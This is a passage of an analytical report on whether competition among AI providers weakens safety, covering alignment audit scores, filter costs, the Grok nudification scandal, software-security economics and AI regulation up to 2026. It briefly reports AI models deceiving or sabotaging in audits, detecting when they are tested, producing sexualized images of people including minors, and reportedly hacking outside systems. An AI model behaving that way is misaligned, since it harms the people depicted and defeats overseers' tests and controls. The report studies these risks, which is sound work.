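Open-weight models can also make other companies' safeguards less valuable. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight models in ability. A closed model's refusals may therefore protect the public for only a few months, which weakens the provider's reason to keep paying for them. OpenAI anticipated this situation in its clause about careless rivals.

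### Whether competition improved alignment

In April 2026 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) that, contrary to the common argument, the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through long, realistic scenarios and tries to elicit deception, flattery, sabotage or help with misuse. Another model then scores the conversation. Misaligned behavior fell substantially during 2025 in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether".

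He adds a broader argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that nobody knows in advance which measures will make people safer. Societies find out by trying things, noticing failures and correcting them, and each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, a company that stops building models also stops learning how to make them safe.

The trend counts against the idea that competition must make models worse, since these companies were competing hard when their scores improved. But it doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. Researchers learned a lot about alignment in those years, published much of it and could apply one another's methods. A monopolist would have had access to the same knowledge and a reason to fix a model that deceives its users. Wildavsky's argument is about learning, and a single company can also learn from its own mistakes.

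xAI is the most awkward case for Rinehart. It faced the same rivals, hired from the same pool of researchers and could use the same kind of auditor, so if competition reliably pushed companies toward alignment, it should have pushed xAI too. A defender could reply that the push comes mainly from business customers, who lose money when an agent misbehaves, and that xAI depended more on consumers and on Musk's ability to raise money. That would fit the formal models in which buyers reward only the safety they can see. But it would also narrow the claim to one part of the market.

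The scores may exaggerate the improvement. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, welcomed the auditor because it gave his team a metric "to hill-climb on", meaning a number to raise step by step. When a company trains its models to do well on a test, the score usually improves more than behavior the test doesn't cover. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. The improvement is probably real, since OpenAI and Anthropic also do better on other groups' tests, but its size is uncertain.

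The number of incidents can also rise even when the rate of misbehavior falls. If the rate halves while people use AI four times as much, the number of incidents doubles. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that work on responsible AI was expanding but not keeping up with deployment.

### What filters cost to run

Filters add to a provider's costs on every request. An input filter checks the user's request, and an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. Its alignment researchers found that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, raised running costs by about 25%. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, an earlier set of production-style filters added 23.7% to computing costs, and their successor adds about 1%.

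The newer system, described in the paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, saves money by using a light filter to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive filter. If the light filter added 0.5% to the cost of every answer, and the expensive one added 25% but ran on only 2% of answers, the average extra cost would be 0.5% + (0.02 × 25%), or 1%. Part of the system also reuses calculations that the main model already performs, so it needs very little additional computing.

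These percentages show how much a provider could save by dropping its filters. The table also includes OpenAI's estimate for monitoring its agents, which is a separate and broader safeguard.

| Safeguard | Added to $100 of computing | Saving on the total bill from dropping it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's earlier filters | $23.70 | 19% |
| Anthropic's newer filters | about $1 | about 1% |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring | about $20 | about 17% |

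A provider with $1 billion in yearly revenue that spends $400 million on computing before filters would pay $95 million a year for the earlier filters or $4 million for the newer ones. If a price war halved its revenue while usage and costs stayed the same, it would have $100 million left before paying for filters. The earlier filters would take almost all of that, and the newer ones would take 4%.

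A provider selling at cost that dropped the earlier filters could have cut its price by almost 20%, as much as OpenAI cut Terra's price in July. Dropping the newer filters would allow a cut of 1%, too little for most customers to notice. Competition may even have helped reduce the cost of filtering, since a company that wants to keep its filters and match its rivals' prices has a good reason to make the filters cheaper.

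Screening adds proportionally more to the cost of cheap models. If Haiku adds 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, using Haiku to screen a model of its own size would roughly double the cost of each answer. A provider that sells a very small model for a few cents per million tokens could not afford that. This is one way low prices could directly weaken safeguards, though filters that reuse the main model's calculations largely avoid the problem.

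Refusing harmless requests may now cost providers more than computing does. The earlier filters raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%, and the newer system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. That rate matters little to someone who asks ten questions a day, but an agent that makes 1,000 requests during a job would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal if refusals were spread evenly. In practice, they are concentrated among users such as biologists, the customers most likely to leave.

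Developing the filters also costs money. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newer system, roughly one person's working year, and FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment. A frontier provider can easily afford that. When such a company has weak filters against dangerous misuse in 2026, a wish to avoid refusals or a lack of interest is a more likely reason than the running cost.

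### Image generators in 2022

Providers of image generators competed in a similar way early on. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and gradually admitted users from a waiting list. The company had removed explicit sexual and violent pictures from the training data, and it blocked users from uploading photos with realistic faces.

On 22 August the British start-up Stability AI published the parameters of Stable Diffusion, a model of comparable quality. Anyone with a good graphics card could run it at home, with no waiting list and nobody monitoring its use. The license prohibited many harmful uses and the code included a filter for explicit pictures, but people who ran the model themselves could ignore the license and disable the filter.

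OpenAI loosened its rules within weeks. On 19 September it began letting users upload and edit photographs of people, and on 28 September it removed the waiting list. It said it had improved its filters and learned from several months of use.

OpenAI was already widening access to its image generator, though the timing is consistent with Stable Diffusion, an open rival, having sped this up. In July OpenAI had begun inviting a million people from its waitlist and charging for images, and another competitor, Midjourney, had opened its service to the public. OpenAI also kept its ban on sexual images. If Stable Diffusion had an effect, it was probably to shorten the period of restricted access. Text providers also seem most willing to give up this kind of safety investment.

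The response to Stability AI's next release is clearer evidence of what users wanted. In November 2022 the company published Stable Diffusion 2.0, after filtering sexual images out of the training data much more strictly than before. Many users complained, partly because the new model drew people badly. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a less strict filter and said it had listened to its users.

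The strict filter had removed many harmless pictures of people as well as sexual images, and users complained about both. Stability AI was in a weak position to resist these complaints because users could keep running the earlier version, which it could not take back. The company therefore had to compete with its own less restricted product.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, xAI's social network X made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted. Users did not need permission from the poster or anyone in the picture. Many asked Grok to undress women or put them in revealing clothes, and Grok published the results in public replies, including some pictures of children.

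The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of 20,000 Grok images to estimate that the tool had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not see users' requests, so it could not determine how many of the images showed real people without their consent. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute later cited the use of Grok to "nudify people including minors" when they gave xAI an F for current harms.

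xAI had treated permissiveness as a selling point well before this. It launched its image and video tool in August 2025 with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. That is how Jagadeesan and colleagues' model expects a newcomer to behave, since it can attract users from larger companies by accepting risks that would damage their reputations. Yet most competitors faced the same market without offering anything similar, so the decision also reflects what xAI's leaders were willing to allow.

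Governments pressed the company before each of its main concessions. Officials in several countries, including India, France and Britain, demanded action in the first days of January. On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, which made abusers easier to identify but also made the feature a paid product. Over the next two days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day, X said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block such images where they were illegal.

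Grok's share of daily users kept growing through February, so customers had given the company little reason to act. Cost wasn't what prevented it from acting either, since X tightened its rules within days once governments threatened to shut it out of their markets.

After X announced the new limits, Grok's public account largely stopped posting sexualized images, but the chatbot still produced them in private. In mid and late January, Reuters journalists uploaded photographs of themselves and their colleagues to the chatbot and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with most of the requests, while chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Meta refused the same ones.

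## Comparable software markets

Governments, not customers, pushed xAI to restrict Grok, but one scandal cannot show what competition does on average. Older software markets are more useful because economists have had time to compare companies with many rivals to companies with few. The nearest equivalent to AI safety in these markets is security, which costs money, slows releases and often protects people who never bought the product.

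### Why insecure software sells

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer bore the burden of proof, which was almost impossible to meet, so the banks grew careless and fraud became epidemic. Anderson and Moore note in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that British banks spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud. Liability affected how well banks protected their customers, and security spending was a poor measure of that protection.

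Software makers bear little liability for flaws in their products, so security has to bring in enough sales to cover its cost. Anderson and Moore think it seldom does, because buyers can't tell a secure program from an insecure one, and often the maker can't either. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars. If half the cars in a town are worth $2,000 and half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which, buyers will offer about $1,500. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price drops to about $1,000. A software maker that spends heavily on security is in the same position as the owner of a good car, because buyers won't pay more for quality they can't see.

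Many victims of insecure software are not the people who bought it. Around 2000, attackers took over ordinary people's computers and used them to flood the websites of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft with traffic. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from attacking Microsoft.

Releasing software early also wins customers. Anderson calls the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational where a product gains value as more people use it. A company building a platform, such as an operating system, also has to attract developers, and security makes their work harder. According to Anderson and Moore, platform makers commonly ignore security while they build their market position, then add too much later to lock customers in.

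The leading AI providers strengthened their safeguards in recent years, while providers were competing for developers. If AI followed this pattern, safeguards should have been weak during that time. Developers can switch between text models so easily that the winner may gain much less than Microsoft did, and businesses that build on a model suffer directly when someone hijacks their agent.

Neither paper compares markets with many rivals to markets with few, so neither can show that more competition means less security. A monopolist's customers can't see flaws any better than customers who can choose among sellers. *An Economic Study of the Effect of Android Platform Fragmentation on Security* (2017) comes closer to the question with a formal model of two competing phone makers. Phone makers change Google's basic system to make their products stand out, and these changes can open security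 holes. In the model, if all buyers can measure security and take it into account, the makers invest in it, and if the changes also cost both makers something, they invest as much as the model allows. In an example where buyers are naive and a regulator fines makers who fall below a minimum, both invest exactly the minimum.

### Selling first and fixing later

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) explain why even a company with no rivals might release buggy software. Writing a patch, a correction to software already in use, costs about the same however many customers there are. If a patch costs $2 million to write, that is $20 per customer for 100,000 customers and 20 cents per customer for 10 million. A carmaker has to repair each faulty car separately, so a larger market gives it no such saving. The more customers a software company expects, the more reason it has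 to release early and fix bugs later.

Another, less obvious result of their model is that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because customers gain from having the product sooner, and the monopolist can't collect all of that gain. Pressure from a rival to release sooner could therefore make people better off if the bugs mostly annoy users and a patch can undo the damage. An earlier release is much harder to defend if the bugs hurt people who don't use the product or do lasting harm before a patch arrives.

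The main studies of competition and software security measure only repairs made after release. This can mislead, because a company can repair faster after release while testing less beforehand.

### Rivals and the speed of security patches

A flaw in shared code can affect products from several companies at once. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, used such cases to estimate how much a vendor's patching speed depends on which other vendors have the same flaw. When the others sell similar products, users can compare the companies' responses and punish the slow ones. This pressure brought patches forward by 52 days on average. Any other affected vendor, rival or not, can also reveal the flaw by patching it first, and that threat brought patches forward by about 24 days.

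Vendors with 10% higher sales also released patches about 2.5 days earlier, presumably because a patch is a fixed cost. This partly offsets the benefit of competition, since a new rival takes sales from existing vendors. If the relationship holds for larger changes, a vendor that lost half its customers would patch about 18 days later, which would cancel a third of the 52-day gain.

The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), again found that rivals and non-rivals with the same flaw both affect how fast a vendor patches. Its data run from 2000 to 2003 and cover many kinds of software. The design is good because a vendor does not choose how many other companies share its flaw. However, the estimates in days are best treated as rough, because widely shared flaws may also attract more attackers and press, and because the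 estimates come from a workshop paper five years older than the published one.

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about web browsers. Browsers are free, so their publishers compete on quality and earn money mainly from the search traffic that users generate. In Jo's model, users who are willing to switch divide themselves among n publishers in proportion to the security each one offers. The level of security that each publisher chooses is then proportional to

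√((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n²),

where B is the share of users who never switch. A monopolist invests nothing, because better security would bring it no new users. Two publishers each choose the highest level, and further entry lowers it, to 94% of the two-publisher level with three publishers, 87% with four and 66% with eight. If half of all users never switch, every level is 29% lower.

The fraction (n − 1)/n² also appears in Polborn's model of a race to build powerful AI. In both models, companies put less effort into whatever they compete on when they have more rivals. Companies in Polborn's model compete on speed at the expense of caution, so more rivals can make the race safer, whereas those in Jo's model compete on security, so more rivals make the products less secure.

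Jo tested the model on 586 browser flaws that three bug-hunting programs reported to publishers between 2007 and 2016. The average patch took 100 days. A regression that accounts for the type of flaw and the age of the software gives these differences:

| Comparison | Difference in time to patch |
| --- | --- |
| One publisher fewer in the market | 5 days sooner |
| One point more severe on a ten-point scale | 5 days sooner |
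| Flaw in Chrome instead of Internet Explorer | 23 days sooner |
| Flaw in Firefox instead of Internet Explorer | 24 days sooner |
| Details published within the program's usual deadline | 49 days sooner |

The number of publishers with more than 0.5% of users ranged from four to eight, so the whole range corresponds to a difference of about 22 days, slightly less than the difference between Firefox and Internet Explorer. Similarly, tests of AI safeguards show larger differences between developers than between one developer's expensive and cheap models.

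The effect of competition is less certain than the number of flaws suggests. Three quarters of the flaws were in Internet Explorer, so the study is largely about Microsoft. All flaws reported in the same calendar quarter also share one count of publishers, which leaves about 40 separate measurements of competition, and Jo's standard errors do not account for this. The last row of the table exaggerates the effect of publicity because the programs normally publish the details once a patch is out, so fast patches cause early publication as well as result from it.

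Jo expected a dominant publisher to behave differently, since many of its users will stay whatever it does. For a publisher with at least 40% of users, the same kind of regression estimates that having one fewer rival makes patches almost 4 days later instead of 5 days sooner, but the difference between the two effects is not statistically significant. A regression designed for counts gives a much larger difference that is significant, but its estimates deserve little weight because it also implies that patches got slower over the decade, whereas the simpler regression implies that they got faster. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) repeated the analysis with data from 2009 to 2018 and also concluded that concentration can speed up patches, but less so when one publisher is too dominant.

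The two sets of findings may be compatible. Arora and colleagues studied flaws that several vendors had at the same time, so customers could see which vendors were slow to fix them. The programs in Jo's study kept flaws confidential for months while the publisher worked on a patch, so hardly any users could have reacted to a delay. Competition may therefore speed up repairs mainly when customers can compare companies' responses. This explanation would also fit the Android model, but it is still a guess because the studies also differ in period, products and how they define a rival.

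### Data collection by mobile apps

Privacy is another quality that customers find hard to judge. *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets* (Kesler, Kummer and Schulte, 2019) followed more than 1.5 million apps in Google's Play Store for over two years. It identified each app's competitors from the similar apps Google suggests alongside it, and estimated market shares from installations and ratings. According to *Apps in Less Competitive Markets Collect More User Data*, a summary from the German research institute ZEW, the study measured data collection by which of 25 sensitive permissions an app requested, such as access to the user's location or contacts.

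Apps collected more data in concentrated markets, and apps with larger market shares collected more. The pattern held across apps, over time and in analyses that used outside changes to separate cause from effect. These findings rely on app permissions, which show what an app can collect rather than what it does collect, and popular apps may request more permissions because they do more. But the large sample and varied methods make this some of the best evidence that weak competition can reduce privacy, a quality similar to safety.

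The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar argument in its 2021 complaint against Facebook, which it accused of offering less privacy than a competitive market would require. Wang (2026), in *Competition and Privacy*, points to research that does not support such claims. One study, by Kummer and Schulte themselves, showed that larger firms collect less sensitive data than smaller ones, and another suggested that larger firms may be better at obtaining informed consent. These results are compatible with the app study, because a large firm may have a small share of many app markets while a tiny one dominates a niche. A large firm also has a reputation to protect across all its products. Wang still considers tests of how changes in competition affect privacy to be among the first of their kind, so the question is far from settled.

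In all of this research, the people whose data an app collects are its users, who can delete it. The findings are therefore relevant to AI providers that train on users' conversations, but they are weak evidence about protection for people who aren't users.

### The price war in cloud computing

Browsers and most apps are free, so they offer no evidence of how falling prices affect security. The closest precedent is cloud computing, in which companies rent out storage and computers over the internet. On 25 March 2014, Google cut its storage prices by about two thirds and its computing prices by about a third. Amazon followed the next day and Microsoft within a week. Amazon charged 15 cents a month for a gigabyte of standard storage in 2006, 3 cents after the 2014 cut, and 2.3 cents from the end of 2016, when the price stopped falling.

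The companies did not weaken their written promises. Amazon kept promising that its storage would be available at least 99.9% of the time. In 2018 it raised its promise for rented computers from 99.95% to 99.99%, which cut the permitted downtime from about 22 minutes a month to about 4. *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (2019) quotes an earlier observation that hosts such as Amazon and Google generally guarantee security to their customers in detailed service agreements, and treats that security as part of how platforms compete.

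Cloud providers sometimes fall short of the uptime they promise. When they do, they usually credit the customer's next bill, and the credit may be far less than the customer lost in the outage. In February 2017, a mistyped command disabled much of Amazon's cloud storage in its largest American region for about four hours. No public record tracks such failures consistently enough to show whether they became more common as prices fell.

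Some protections did arrive late. For years, customers accidentally left files open to the whole internet. Amazon introduced a single setting to prevent this in 2018 but didn't turn it on by default for new storage until 2023. This roughly fits the order Anderson and Moore would expect, in which a company puts ease of use first and tightens security after it has won its market. Amazon may also have delayed the change because a stricter default can break customers' existing software.

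The harm from falling prices was clearest where a seller failed. In September 2013, before the largest price cuts, the storage company Nirvanix ran out of money and at first gave its customers about two weeks to retrieve their data. HP closed its public cloud in early 2016. An AI provider in Nirvanix's position would also have to protect its models' parameters from theft when it could no longer pay for security.

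Cloud prices fell by more than 80% without any visible decline in promised reliability. Part of that fall came from cheaper disks and chips, as part of the fall in AI prices has come from better algorithms, so sellers did not have to absorb all of it in their margins. The customers were mostly businesses, which notice an outage within minutes. The precedent supports Zuckerberg's argument as it applies to faults that customers notice quickly, but it provides no evidence about harms that customers don't mind.

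### When customers want leniency

Measuring those harms cleanly requires looking outside software. Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, although pollution from a dirty car harms everyone. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The paper argues that competition has this effect especially where facilities can't compete on price, because a lenient test is then one of the few things they can offer.

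Free chatbots and image generators are in a similar position, since their price can't fall below zero. A provider that wants more free users has to offer something else, such as a better model, a higher usage limit or fewer refusals. xAI's "spicy" setting is an example of the last. Providers that charge by the token can also compete by cutting prices, so they may face less pressure to be lenient.

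AI providers that choose their own evaluators may be tempted to pick lenient ones, as drivers are when they choose a test station. Anderson described this problem in security certification. Under the American Orange Book system, the government evaluated products it meant to rely on. Its European successor made the vendor pay for the evaluation, and a later international scheme, the Common Criteria, kept that arrangement. This gave vendors a reason to look for the evaluator that asked the fewest questions. Officials could withdraw an evaluator's license, but Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. Zuckerberg's suggestion that labs hire independent evaluators on their own would recreate this incentive unless someone else chose the evaluator.

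More competitors do not always mean more misconduct. In a formal model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specializing, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. Digitally undressing a woman in a photograph has an obvious victim, unlike passing a polluting car in an emissions test. This may help explain why chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Meta refused the requests that Grok accepted, although fear of publicity would explain it just as well.

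### How far the comparison carries over

Distributing another copy of a browser costs its publisher almost nothing, as does protecting that copy once a patch exists. An AI filter adds to the cost of every answer, so a price war gives providers a reason to cut back on filtering. Browser security never faced that pressure, so the older evidence from browsers may be too optimistic about safeguards of this kind. The difference is shrinking as filters get cheaper, and it hardly matters for safety training, which is closer to a patch because the provider pays for it once and every user gets it.

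Hosted models are easier to fix than software that customers install. Jo notes that Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the program locked computers around the world in May 2017. The victims had not installed it. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of 8.4 million computers and 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs, found further risks from duplicate installations and from code shared between programs, because a user may update one copy and leave another exposed. A provider that runs its own model can change it for everyone in an afternoon. *Patching the Cloud* points out that a company that hosts its software also bears a larger share of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves.

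Being able to fix a model easily after release does not necessarily make the release safer. A provider that can correct a model quickly has more reason to sell it early and fix it later. The provider can also loosen safeguards as easily as it tightens them, and SecureBio recorded changes in both directions in repeated tests.

Open-weight models are harder to repair than any of the older products. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one or alter the copies people have made. Windows users have some reason to install an update, because putting it off puts their own files at risk. Someone who uses an open-weight model to make fake nudes has a strong reason to avoid the safer version, a problem with no good equivalent in the older markets.

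Customers notice an AI model's refusal or wrong answer at once, but a tendency to help with biological weapons is as hard for them to see as a security flaw in Windows. Anderson's arithmetic on testing applies to such hidden faults. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is 1%. (Anderson gives 10%, which does not follow from his figures.) If there are similarly many ways to trick a model, another month of searching will remove few of them, and blocking a whole class of attack will help far more. A rushed provider would then do the most damage by skipping such general defenses.

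Outsiders can make hidden quality visible. Anderson and Moore discuss Stuart Schechter's proposal for open markets in undiscovered software flaws. The price of a flaw would give buyers a reasonable measure of a program's security, because flaws cost more to find in more secure software. FAR.AI applies much the same idea to AI by comparing what it costs to defeat different providers' safeguards. Unlike Akerlof's car buyers, who cannot tell good cars from bad, AI buyers can look up this cost, although those who don't care about harm to others may not do so.

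The comparison is weakest for the largest harms. August, Dao and Kim put the cost of WannaCry in the billions of dollars. NotPetya, another attack that year, cost the shipping company Maersk alone between $200 million and $300 million and halted operations at 76 port terminals. These losses were severe, but companies restored their systems and resumed business. The harms that OpenAI's framework covers include mass deaths, which cannot be undone. If competition also shortened the testing that might have prevented such harm, faster patches would do little to make up for it.

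The effect of adding companies also depends on how their efforts combine. Anderson and Moore distinguish systems whose safety depends on everyone's total effort, which become more reliable as more people contribute, from systems whose safety depends on the least careful member, which become less reliable. Research on finding faults depends mostly on total effort, since providers can learn from each other. Preventing misuse depends more on the least careful provider, because a criminal can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. Competition could therefore make the average provider safer but misuse easier, if one new entrant is careless. Browser flaws are different because an attacker has to exploit whatever software the victim has installed.

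Disclosure rules make it harder to credit competition for the good results in the older markets. The programs in Jo's study gave publishers three, four or six months before making a flaw public, but did not always enforce the deadline. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Anderson and Moore report that public disclosure led to faster fixes and more attacks, but also to fewer reported flaws over time.

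Software vendors patched faster mainly when someone else could expose their delay, either a rival with the same flaw or a researcher with a deadline for publishing it. Liability was weak in most software markets, and vendors passed nearly all the risk to their customers. Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made it bear that risk. Disclosure deadlines are less settled for AI providers, and publishing a way around a model's refusals is riskier when the model is open-weight, because nobody can fix the copies already downloaded.

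## What the law requires, and what changed when rules arrived

Most new AI laws rely on disclosure, the same pressure that made software vendors patch faster. California and the European Union already require large developers to publish how they manage risk and to report serious accidents. New York and Illinois will require the same from January 2027. The industry is therefore now regulated, though people still often call it unregulated. But outside China, a provider can release a text or image model without first convincing a regulator that it is safe.

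### Duties before, at and after release

These are the main duties as of December 2026. The American entries are the duties of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Place | Before release | At release | After harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 53, since January 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish a summary of risk tests | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
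| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315, from January 2027) | As in California, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | As in California | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| EU (AI Act) | Test the most powerful models and reduce their risks | Document the model and mark its output | Report serious incidents |
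| China | Pass a security assessment and register public services | Label output | Remove illegal content, correct the model and inform officials |
| UK | No general duty | No general duty | Platforms remove illegal content; ordinary liability applies |

California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each large developer must have a framework for managing such risks, but it sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An analysis for the California Assembly called this approach "very light-touch".

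The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. At its May 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic took in that much about every 11 minutes.

The law does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that is already available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same one. But if OpenAI lowered its safeguards under its framework's clause about careless rivals, it would still be following its framework, as the law requires.

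New York's law requires the same frameworks and release reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. This rulemaking power may matter more than the shorter reporting deadline, since the office could add detail without a new vote in the legislature.

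Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a significant new obligation with no analog in California or New York law". Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. However, the audits check compliance with a company's own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it closely.

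The EU's AI Act applies to providers regardless of their revenue. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must also test it, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Most large Western developers signed a voluntary code that gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, though Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $1.4 billion for a company with $47 billion in revenue.

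An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act, moving the deadlines for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. It also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The dates for general-purpose models' duties did not change. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. The deadline is 2 August 2026 for systems that entered the market on or after that day and 2 December for older ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

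China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. An accompanying standard sets numerical targets. For example, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Many of the forbidden questions are political, which may help explain why DeepSeek could operate legally in China even though its models did badly in American safety tests.

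Britain has no general AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The Online Safety Act, the basis of the investigation into X over Grok, applies mainly to platforms where users share content and to search services. It allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

### Laws on fake nudes

The American frontier laws do little about image generators. Most specialized ones need far less computing power than the laws' threshold, and fake nudes would not fit the definition of a catastrophe, however many were made.

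Other laws deal with these harms. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In Britain, it has been a crime since February 2026 to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

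These laws mainly apply to the user who makes or posts the picture and the platform that hosts it. The EU's July amendment also applies to the tool, adding "nudification" tools to the list of prohibited AI, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*. Such a ban affects competition more directly than a duty to publish does, because a provider can no longer legally win European customers by offering the feature.

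### Washington's position

Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier models, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to stop states from passing their own. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it also cut some broadband funding to states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws.

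Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. His argument is still untested. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, so a lawsuit can weaken a rule even without a court ruling.

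The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her version will have better prospects once Democrats take control of the House in January.

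Federal review of new models is voluntary. According to King & Spalding, a May draft of an executive order reportedly included 90 days of review, before David Sacks urged the president to reconsider. A leading company could lose most of its lead in 90 days. The order Trump signed in June set no such period and created a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities.

The administration also kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In September a group of advocates asked it to publish the document (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Smaller labs have their own reason to object, because the large companies reviewed the framework with the White House. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warned that keeping it secret may give some companies a head start.

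### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads or senior executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
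2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The fourth layer addresses a weakness. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to ignore a board committee that received such warnings directly.

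But the accord creates no legal duty or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. The accord also doesn't limit how fast they develop new models, and in Gan's model of the race, audits without such a limit leave most of the danger in place. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

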